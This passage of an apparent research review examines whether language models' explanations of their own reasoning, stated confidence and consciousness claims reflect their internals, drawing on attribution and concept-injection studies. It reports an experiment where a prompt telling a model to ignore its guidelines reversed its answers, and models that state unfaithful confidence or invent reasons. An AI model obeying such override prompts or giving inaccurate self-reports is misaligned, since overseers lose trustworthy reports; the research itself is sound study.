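They then used a larger model to look for the answers in the 500 most influential passages for each question, and checked its findings by hand.

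| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The count for reasoning was generous because it included cases where one passage contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21.

The difference may have arisen because the answers to the reasoning questions were not in the 5 million passages. Ruis and colleagues searched a random subset and found at least one reasoning step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in passages outside the top 500, but only three steps in total for the slope questions and equations. The answer search is therefore fairly good evidence against retrieval for arithmetic, but much weaker evidence for the other two tasks, where there may have been little to retrieve.

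The influential passages often contained similar calculations with other numbers. Passages that showed how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Another was a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. The multiple-choice question is teaching material, but the function's author may not have been trying to teach anyone.

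Code was important for all three tasks. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, appeared among the top passages about ten times as often as expected from its share of the training data, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often. Both were also overrepresented among the passages that made the written solutions less likely, so code has a strong influence but doesn't always help. For factual questions, the main sources included Wikipedia and trivia.

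Individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Their influence also varied less between questions. This suggests that the models draw on a broad set of passages when they reason.

The main limitation is that Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the passages they found were so relevant, and I see no strong reason to disagree for arithmetic this simple.

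Ruis and colleagues also searched only pretraining data, although the model versions that wrote the solutions had been further trained on instructions. On small fine-tuning datasets, they confirmed that removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They could not run this check on the pretraining data.

Developers have also changed what they put into pretraining. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes several recent studies that add reasoning examples at this stage instead of waiting until post-training. In one, by Akter and colleagues, moving the same examples to post-training did not give the full benefit. The documents behind a current model's step-by-step solution might therefore be solutions that a developer selected or generated for training, rather than lessons that people wrote for each other.

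### Whether tutorials stand out

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) sorts influential documents by topic and format. This comes closer to addressing whether teaching material matters more than other text.

Researchers used TrackStar on OLMo3-7B, a model with public training data. They sampled about 5.7 million documents from 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics (such as literature) and 24 formats (such as tutorials). Influence scores for single documents are noisy, so they averaged the scores within each group. They did this for four multiple-choice tests, two of reasoning and two of knowledge.

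To check the results, the researchers used unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it forget chosen documents. For each topic, they compared the effects of forgetting the most influential documents and forgetting random ones. The table lists the three formats with the highest average influence on each test, measured in standard deviations above the average group. It also shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot influential documents than when it forgot random ones.

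| Test | Most influential formats | Extra accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | Documentation (1.97), academic writing (0.66), truncated pages (0.56) | −0.26 points |
| Science and maths knowledge (MMLU STEM) | Documentation (2.29), legal notices (1.24), academic writing (0.57) | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge (MMLU Social Sciences) | Documentation (2.40), academic writing (1.10), legal notices (1.08) | 0.17 points |
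| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | Customer support (1.07), documentation (0.44), FAQs (0.35) | 1.60 points |

Tutorials are not among the top three formats for any test. For science reasoning, technical documentation stands out far more than any other format. Some of the other results are hard to explain by the knowledge the pages contain. For example, it's not clear what truncated pages, which include those cut off by a paywall, would teach a model about science.

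In their unlearning experiments, Matlin and colleagues found clear support for the influence scores only for social reasoning. For science reasoning, making the model unlearn influential documents did slightly less damage than making it unlearn random ones, so these results give no causal support for the ranking of formats on that test.

Even a reliable ranking would not show whether pedagogical text influences written reasoning. The "tutorial" format covers recipes, DIY instructions and how-to guides, and there is no separate format for textbooks or worked solutions. The groups also leave out the parts of the training data devoted to mathematics, educational code and scientific preprints, which probably contain many worked solutions. The queries were answers to multiple-choice questions, so the study did not trace any step-by-step reasoning.

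A group's total influence depends on how many documents it contains as well as their average influence. If the average tutorial had a tenth of the influence of the average page of documentation, but the corpus contained 50 times as many tutorials, tutorials would have five times as much total influence as documentation. Matlin and colleagues deliberately sampled similar numbers of documents from large and small groups, so their results describe the typical document in a group rather than the group's total influence.

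They later repeated the work on two other models with public training data. Unlearning again had selective effects, but which groups were influential depended on the training corpus. It would be risky to assume that any format has the same importance for Claude as for OLMo.

### Learning a pattern from text that does not contain it

Counting lessons among the top documents could also miss many of the sources. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much models learn about a grammatical pattern from sentences that do not contain it.

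Researchers trained five small models, each with about 67 million parameters, on sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. In one pair, the correct sentence was "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the incorrect one ended in "herself". They then excluded every training sentence that matched their rules for the pattern and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

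In every model and for every pattern, removing these sentences and retraining from scratch lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

The sentences were also specific to each pattern. Removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by 0.3 points. The sentences for a pattern met some of its structural conditions, such as a certain arrangement of clauses, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

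For five patterns, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself. This did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. They suggest that the model may still have learned from the direct examples that remained.

This is stronger causal evidence than Ruis and colleagues or Matlin and colleagues could offer, because it comes from retraining on the original task. But the models were tiny, results about grammar may not apply to arithmetic, and the largest losses were generally on patterns the models had not learned well.

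If written reasoning works similarly, a model could learn to write "first do this, then carry that over" partly from recipes, legal arguments or program code with the same structure. So an auditor who found few arithmetic lessons among the top documents could not conclude that the explanation was original.

### Written carrying after post-training

All of the large-model studies so far traced pretraining data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined the later training stages instead, without using attribution. It compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums with two, four or six digits. The first was trained on example answers, the second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the final version was trained further with rewards for answers that could be checked automatically.

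Writing out the steps improved the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain among the three versions. However, this gain was not significantly different from the first version's. Dalton then gave each version reasoning written by the other two. All three were more accurate when they continued from the final version's reasoning, which suggests that post-training had made the written steps themselves more useful.

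The final version did not seem to contain more information about carries than the first. Dalton trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's activations, and they detected carries about equally well in both versions. Attempts to change the carry inside the model mostly failed. The more successful of two methods for swapping activations between problems produced the expected answer in only 1.6 percent of cases for the first version and 12.5 percent for the final one. The probes therefore show that the information was present, but not that the models used it to add.

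Dalton also tested whether the models used the carries they had written down, by preventing them from attending to parts of their reasoning. Hiding only the line that applied a carry was no more disruptive than hiding a random line, but also hiding the line that calculated the carry disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding two random lines. With only one of these lines hidden, the model could probably recover the carry from the other.

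This is some evidence that writing out the carries helps the final version add, though hiding both lines also affected other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing. The study covers one family of models and can't separate the effects of the rewards from those of the data used at each stage. Even so, the three versions share the same pretraining, so differences in how useful their written carries are must come from later training. A trace limited to pretraining could therefore be misleading.

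### Solving a problem and describing the solution

When the final version of Olmo writes "carry the 1" in the middle of a sum, it can use that step to reach the answer. Claude wrote "carried the 1" after the answer, so the phrase is a claim about something that has already happened.

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. traced the steps a model writes while solving a problem. Their results make it likely that training documents showing a procedure would also influence a model's account of having used it. For example, a lesson that makes a model more likely to write "subtract the y-values, then divide" will probably also make it more likely to write "I subtracted the y-values, then divided".

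Unfortunately, this would fit either hypothesis about self-explanations, since a true report would draw on the same lessons as a recycled one.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on worked arithmetic in Indonesian, based on GASING, a teaching method that proceeds from left to right. The model first learned to follow the written procedure. Later in training, it could also retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps, which the researchers compare to mental arithmetic.

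Suppose this model was asked how it reached an answer and described the GASING procedure. That description would be more accurate if the model had followed the steps than if it had retrieved the result. But tracing the description to training data would lead to GASING lessons in both cases, because the model was trained only on those lessons.

Finding different sources for a model's solutions and explanations would be more informative. For example, its solutions might depend mostly on code and bare sums, and its explanations on forum posts by people describing their homework. That would support the view of Lindsey and colleagues that models learn to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It still wouldn't show that the explanation didn't depend on the computation, since a model could learn a method from one set of documents and the vocabulary for reporting it from another.

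The correlations that Ruis and colleagues found point to a further difficulty. If the same passages influence every question of a given type, a trace of "I carried the 1" will probably return much the same lessons for 36+59 as for 27+48, even if the model carried in one sum and used another method in the other.

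## Self-reports that have been traced: confidence and consciousness

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run training data attribution on a model's account of how it solved a problem. The closest work on self-explanations tries to improve them instead. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether models can learn to describe their own internal mechanisms, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built from the input words that most affected each answer. It finds those words with feature attribution, which scores the words in a prompt rather than the documents in a training corpus.

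Two studies from 2026 traced other kinds of self-report, one looking at how confident models say they are and the other at whether they claim to be conscious. Neither directly tests explanations like Claude's, because "I carried the 1" describes a step in one computation. A stated confidence of 0.9 doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, and "I am not conscious" isn't about any particular answer. But the studies show what researchers can learn, and what they can get wrong, when they look for the sources of a model's statements about itself.

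### Tracing a stated confidence

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) introduced a method called TracVC. They wanted to know whether a model's stated confidence owes more to training documents about the topic or to documents that merely contain the language of confidence. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and have it give only a short answer. Then ask for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct.
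2. Use BM25 to find the ten training documents most similar to the question and answer (the content documents) and the ten most similar to the request for a probability and the number the model gave (the confidence documents). Search the pretraining and post-training data separately.
3. Score each document by gradient similarity, which here means the cosine of the angle between the document's gradient and the gradient for the exchange with the model.
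4. Compare every content document with every confidence document, which makes 100 comparisons per question for each body of data. Divide the number of comparisons that content documents win by the number that confidence documents win.

A ratio above 1 means documents about the topic usually score higher. Xia and colleagues calculated it for 4,817 questions from five standard sets, mostly with OLMo models because their training data is public.

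| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Both, leaving out the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

These differences are moderate. Assuming there were no ties, content documents won about 44 percent of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B, 59 percent for OLMo2-7B and 54 percent for OLMo-7B.

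Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three, may mimic the way people express certainty without basing its confidence on what it has learned about the topic. They also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns in their training data. If they are right, the model's stated confidence would be close to a recycled explanation, such as when a model repeats how people describe carrying in addition.

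### Whether the ratio measures confidence

The main problem is that the gradient reflects how well the model predicts the whole exchange, including the question, its own answer, the 21-word request for a probability and the number it gives. The researchers wrote most of that text. A document could score highly because it helps the model predict their request, even if it has no effect on whether the model replies 0.9 or 0.5.

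The last column of the table supports this worry. When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the exchange, the ratios hardly changed. They take this to mean the method is robust to variations in the stated confidence. But the method is supposed to explain the stated confidence, so a score that stays the same without it probably reflects the rest of the exchange. It would be more informative to put everything except the number in the prompt, then use an influence contrast between the number the model gave and a different one.

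BM25 selects documents that share words with the exchange, and TracVC's choice of parameters then makes the influence score favour shared words too. TracVC uses only the gradient for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A document produces a gradient only for the tokens it contains, so the product of two such gradients comes entirely from tokens that the document and the exchange have in common.

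Xia and colleagues took this approach from Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), who argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that the gradient for a word also reflects the word's context, because it passes back through all the higher layers. Common tokens, such as start and end markers, can also link documents that share no ordinary words. On three text classification tasks, removing the examples that this method ranked highest changed the model's predictions 4 to 10 times as much as removing those chosen with the last layer.

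More recently, Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added errors to training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the middle attention layers were better at identifying the harmful examples. Neither study tested stated confidence, but there is now less reason to rely on embeddings alone.

### A few documents and three ways to compare them

TracVC scores only the documents that BM25 retrieves, and some of these are odd. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the highest-scoring document for OLMo2-13B was a grammar exercise mentioning the book *Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians*. It counted as a content document because it contains the word "Alcatraz". For a question about the genre of Foxy Brown, a page on how to write confidence intervals scored highly for OLMo-7B and counted as a confidence document.

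The confidence documents are also much less varied than the content documents. The request for a probability was always the same, so the search for confidence documents differed between questions only in the number the model had given. Every time a model answered 0.9, the search would have returned the same ten documents from each body of data. The ratio for OLMo2-13B was below 1 on all five sets of questions, but these results may not be independent, because they may depend on the same few dozen documents.

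The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how one compares the scores. More than half the time, its single most influential document was a confidence document from the pretraining data, which agrees with the ratio of 0.78. But content documents had the higher average score. Three invented scores of each kind show how this can happen:

- Content documents: 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, an average of 0.05.
- Confidence documents: 0.06, 0.06 and −0.03, an average of 0.03.

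A confidence document has the top score, and confidence documents score higher in six of the nine comparisons, for a ratio of 0.5. Yet content documents have the higher average, because one confidence document has a very low score. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less. This is reasonable, but the claim that OLMo2-13B mimics the language of certainty shouldn't depend on the choice of measure.

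The scores for OLMo2-13B were also small. On the Alcatraz question, its top document scored 0.029, while the top documents for the other two models scored above 0.2. The retrieved documents may all have had little influence on the larger model's confidence, in which case the ratio only compares one weak influence with another.

Some of the documents may not have been in the training data. Xia and colleagues searched a public corpus called Dolma v1.7 for all three models, but according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the OLMo 2 pretraining mix came from DCLM, a different collection of web pages. A gradient method scores any text, whether or not the model trained on it. This mismatch can't explain the whole result, because the ratio for OLMo2-13B was also below 1 on post-training data, where the researchers searched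 the sets its developers had used.

The suggestion about size rests on one model with 13 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Xia and colleagues also tested 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using post-training data, and the ratios for those models were close to or below 1. So something other than size could easily explain why OLMo2-13B differs from the two smaller OLMo models.

### Learning the language of confidence

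Even if a better method confirmed that confidence documents influence the number a model gives more than content documents do, that wouldn't show that the model was mimicking. One high-scoring post-training document was a conversation in which an assistant names Lisbon as the capital of Portugal and then says it is close to 100 percent likely to be right. A model could have learned to report its own confidence accurately from conversations like this one, just as a true report of carrying would use textbook words.

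Conversely, content documents could make a model confident just because the topic is familiar, even if its answer is wrong. TracVC can't separate these cases, because it doesn't measure the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy.

For OLMo2-13B, the ratio was higher on questions that the model answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.53, but this pattern did not appear in the two smaller OLMo models. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B draws on relevant training examples when it gets an answer right. The search method could also explain the correlation. BM25 searched for the model's answer as well as the question, so a search that included a correct answer would be more likely to retrieve a document that states the fact.

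Xia and colleagues describe TracVC as an initial step and acknowledge the limits of BM25 and the lack of a comparison with other influence methods. The results offer a useful first look at which kinds of document have gradients that resemble these exchanges, but they are weak evidence about why the models gave the numbers they did.

### Counting denials in the training data

Šekrst studied models' claims about consciousness with a simpler method than estimating influence. Šekrst counted phrases in the training data and tracked how models' statements changed across checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The checkpoints included 34 of Pythia-410M, 32 of OLMo 2 1B and two of the larger Pythia-1.4B. Šekrst also used three versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of post-training.

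A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question with more questions. Šekrst therefore had the models complete various texts, including a plain question and answer, a story about a chatbot, and a sentence that began by telling the model it had no inner life. The study collected about 90,000 completions.

Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts online. For OLMo 2, Šekrst counted phrases in Dolma v1.7, which is newer and contains such transcripts. The table shows how often four phrases occur per billion tokens.

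| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Example dialogues for post-training | Preference data for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma and 1,737 times in the example dialogues, which contain only about 0.65 billion tokens. The phrase's high count in the preference data doesn't show that the developers preferred it, because that data includes both the answers they wanted and the ones they wanted the model to avoid.

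Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would pick up the language of denial from newer web text. To test this, Šekrst gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" 0.13 percent of the six words' combined probability and "access" 96 percent. After the first billion tokens, "feelings" never rose above about 2 percent. The model was probably following ordinary English, since "I don't have access" appears in Dolma about 34 times as often as "I don't have feelings".

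Post-training on example dialogues then raised the share for "feelings" from 0.13 to 25 percent. The prediction had failed, but the result helped to locate the change in a single stage of training. The model had already been trained on far more text without developing the habit.

The pretrained model could already write a chatbot's words in a story, and post-training made the chatbot's voice the default. Of the 765 completions in which OLMo 2 described itself as an AI during pretraining, 74 percent came from the prompt about a chatbot in a story.

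Dolma is a stand-in for the actual training data here too. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) confirms that the 1B model trained on the same DCLM-based mix as the larger versions, and Šekrst acknowledges that the counts for OLMo 2 are approximate. The actual mix might contain the phrase more or less often than Dolma does. This uncertainty affects the explanation for the failed prediction, but not the failure itself, which Šekrst measured directly in the model.

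### A denial that depends on the prompt

When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model directly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers (92 percent). When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 (76 percent). With only 25 answers each, the true rates could be from about 75 to 98 percent for the denials and 57 to 89 percent for the claims, but chance can't explain a reversal this large.

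Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the answers. When Šekrst asked for one word without hedging, the model denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When the prompt asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

The later stages of post-training had opposite effects on the model's answers to the two main prompts. Across ten plain questions on topics such as feelings, pain and memory, the share of affirmative answers fell from 25 percent after training on the example dialogues to 8 percent in the finished model. But when the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines, claims to be conscious rose from 12 to 76 percent over the same stages. This suggests that post-training did not give the model a settled view of itself, which should have moved both rates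 in the same direction.

Even the formatting had a large effect. Chatbots normally receive hidden markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When the prompt said that the model had no inner life, removing these markers lowered the share of denials from 92 to 49 percent, below the 54 percent for the model before post-training. Part of the drop may be confusion, because plain text is unusual input for a model trained on marked conversations. Still, much of the denial seems to depend on the model answering in a marked assistant turn.

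Šekrst classified the answers by matching words, so "no" usually counted as a denial and "yes" as an affirmation. Only the first 300 characters of each answer were stored. This works well enough for direct questions but would miss a later qualification. The models were also far smaller than current chatbots, and Šekrst does not claim the results settle anything about those.

### A source in a small part of the data

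Across the checkpoints, OLMo 2's habit of denial appeared only after the example dialogues, which make up less than one part in 5,000 of the training tokens. This suggests that searching Dolma for "as an AI language model" would be misleading, because it would return hundreds of web pages, any of which might look like the source of the denials.

The relevant part could be even smaller. OLMo 2 used a version of the dialogues described in *Tulu 3* (2024), which include 24 "hardcoded" prompts, each repeated ten times, for a total of 240 out of 939,344. An earlier version has a subset with the same name, which *Atlas-Chat* (2024) describes as prompts that ensure the model correctly answers questions about its identity or creators. Nobody has shown that these 240 prompts cause the denials. The phrase occurs 1,737 times, so most occurrences probably come from elsewhere. Another 100,000 prompts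 come from real conversations with GPT-4, so some of OLMo 2's language about itself may have come from GPT-4.

A model's habit of saying that it carried the 1 could likewise depend on a few post-training dialogues. The parallel isn't exact, because pretraining data contains many textbooks on carrying but few uses of the phrase "as an AI language model".

Šekrst's evidence identifies a stage of training more convincingly than particular documents, because the example dialogues changed many things at once and Šekrst did not retrain the model without the ones that contain denials. Changes in how often phrases appear may also fail to explain changes in the model's probabilities, even when both move in the same direction. After training on the example dialogues, OLMo 2 became less likely to produce sentences like "I feel anxious today" relative to sentences like "You feel anxious today", and first-person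 phrases of this type were also relatively less common in the dialogues than in Dolma. But among the seven pairs of sentences that Šekrst could compare, the pairs whose frequencies changed most were not the ones whose probabilities changed most (the correlation was −0.38). Seven pairs are too few to settle the matter, and Šekrst draws no conclusion from them.

### Why a trained denial is no better than a trained claim

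Training gives little reason to expect that a model's denials that it has feelings reflect its internal states. In preference training, whoever compares the model's answers can't see whether it has feelings, so the training would reward a false denial as readily as a true one.

Šekrst applies the same reasoning to a model's claim to be conscious and to its denial. Anyone who quotes either as evidence is quoting the result of the model's training. This criticism applies to a developer who trains a model to deny being conscious and then cites the denial to reassure users, but not to people who doubt that current models are conscious for reasons other than the denials.

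Post-training can teach models more than phrases. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect states that researchers had added to their activations. In OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability emerged with preference training. In another experiment, suppressing the model's tendency to refuse requests made it better at detecting such states, and the researchers suggest that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. So post-training could improve a model's access to its internal states and also teach it to deny having them.

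### The missing measure of the state

TracVC and Šekrst's study both lack an independent measure of the state the model reports. Xia and colleagues know what confidence a model stated and whether its answer was correct, but not how confident it was internally. Šekrst knows when the model began to deny being conscious, but cannot check whether it is conscious.

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its internal signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while their internal signals still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A confidence number stated by such a model would therefore be a poor report of those signals.

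A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, did better. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the model forms a representation of confidence at the line break just after the answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. When they copied the activations at that point from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question did not have this effect.

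They also tested whether the model was only reporting how probable its own words had been. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. This suggests that the model had also evaluated its answer in some way not captured by these probabilities.

This is good but imperfect evidence by Šekrst's standard, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by what the model said, so the state might be only a disposition to say a certain number. However, the same activations contained information about whether the answer was correct, which doesn't depend on what the model said. Šekrst makes a stronger version of this objection to an experiment by Junsol Kim and colleagues, who used a direction in a model's activations to alter its claims about consciousness. They had found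 that direction by comparing claims of consciousness with denials.

TracVC's ratio can't show whether a model is only mimicking the language of certainty. Gemma was doing more than that, since the swap changed its stated confidence without changing the text, and this would still be true if TracVC gave it a ratio of 0.78. OLMo2-13B could still be only mimicking, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't test OLMo.

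Another solution is to create the state that the model will report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented decision-makers, gave each one random weights for five attributes, and trained models on 5,000 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data. The models' answers about how heavily they had weighted each attribute correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not guess the weights; their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

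No training document could have supplied those answers directly, so the models were not reciting them. They might still have been recalling facts about their own preferences learned during training, without observing how they made any particular choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) investigates this kind of case by looking inside models with planted preferences. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the internal processes for making choices and for describing them were more similar than in other models.

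Researchers can't run a comparable experiment on consciousness, because nobody knows how to plant it in a model or which activations would reveal it. A model's explanation of how it added two numbers is much better suited to attribution, because researchers can compare both the explanation and the training documents that influenced it with a separately traced computation, such as the one for 36+59.

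## Whether explanations depend on the model's internals

Reading more transcripts can't show whether a model's explanation depends on the computation behind its answer. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, an explanation that leaves out a cause looks the same whether the model ignored that cause while explaining itself or used it without mentioning it. Researchers therefore have to change something inside the model and see whether its explanation changes too.

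The experiments so far mostly concern states simpler than a method of adding numbers, such as a single planted concept or the effect of a hint on an answer.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell when a researcher has put a concept into their activations. The technique, called concept injection, has four steps:

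1. Give the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the vector to the model's activations while it processes the question and writes its reply. On control trials, add nothing.

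To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey chose the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials.

So when Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought, its report is much stronger evidence than a denial would be. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3 percent. If half of all trials contained an injection, and the model detected 20 percent of them, at least 87 percent of its reports would be right. A denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 percent.

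The prompt is the same on both kinds of trial, so the difference in the replies must come from the activations. Lindsey calls the requirement that replies depend on the activations "grounding". Comparing the two kinds of trial tests this by changing the computation and checking whether the explanation changes.

An injected bread vector also makes a model more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has detected anything, so the prompt puts the question about detection first. In another version, Lindsey invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming an injection. The model still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials. Injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make the model answer "yes" more often.

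The ability depends heavily on the prompt and training. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injection. Models without post-training gave many false alarms and showed no ability overall. Lindsey ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

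Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model how it reached an answer. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

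The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so Claude's account of its earlier output depended on an earlier internal state. But Claude also invented reasons why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection. It can therefore be that only some of the claims in an answer depend on the model's internals.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's measure combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two abilities separately for 821 concepts in two large open models. The rates depended on the layer where they injected the concept.

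| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

About 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. For example, a model with an injected concept of bread might have guessed "toast".

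Two further experiments suggest that detection and identification work differently. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's reply to the instructions, "Ok.", with the concept itself ("Bread."). At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised correct identification from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, but detection only from 22.7 to 34.1 percent. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, correct identification fell sharply. This suggests that many correct answers came from the injection pushing the model towards the word rather than from the model recognising the concept.

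Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people detect that something happened and then guess what it was. A model could explain a sum in the same way. It might detect that it had calculated 95 rather than remembered it, but have no access to how. It would then fill in the most familiar method, so "carried the 1" would be a guess, as "apple" was.

Some of the detections are doubtful, though. At many layers, the models were as likely to say "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked the models about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, in 29 percent of trials Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the effect seems real, but the raw detection rates overstate it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise warns that interventions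 can make models more likely to answer "yes".

### Whether the models detect injections or just something unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may notice that something is odd without specifically detecting a change to their activations. Lindsey's design can't distinguish these possibilities, because the only unusual trials are the ones with injections.

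Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had shown much the same pattern as Claude on the original task, often classified these trials as injections. Even when they could report a manipulated prompt instead, they did not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. With one wording, Llama labelled 40 percent of the real injections as injections and 38 percent as manipulated prompts. It labelled only 17 percent of the manipulated prompts as injections, so it may have had some ability to tell them apart, but the rates varied widely between concepts. With another wording, it did no better than chance.

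Asking a model *where* an injection happened is a harder test, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that it avoids some of the problems with yes-or-no questions. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters had to identify which of ten positions in the text had received an injection. All three beat the 10 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the concept words appeared in the text with no injection, so an out-of-place word doesn't explain the result. The result partly answers Singh and colleagues, although a model could still be locating something odd without recognising it as an injection.

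Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard, under which introspection requires one of the model's states to represent another. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, but it would not count as introspection by this standard.

An auditor of explanations doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the rule's message would depend on the internal state, which is enough to show that it isn't recycled. Lederman and Mahowald's finding is a bigger problem for self-explanations, because an explanation is only useful if its content is right. A model that could detect only that it had used *some* method could not identify which one.

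### Models trained to describe their own computations

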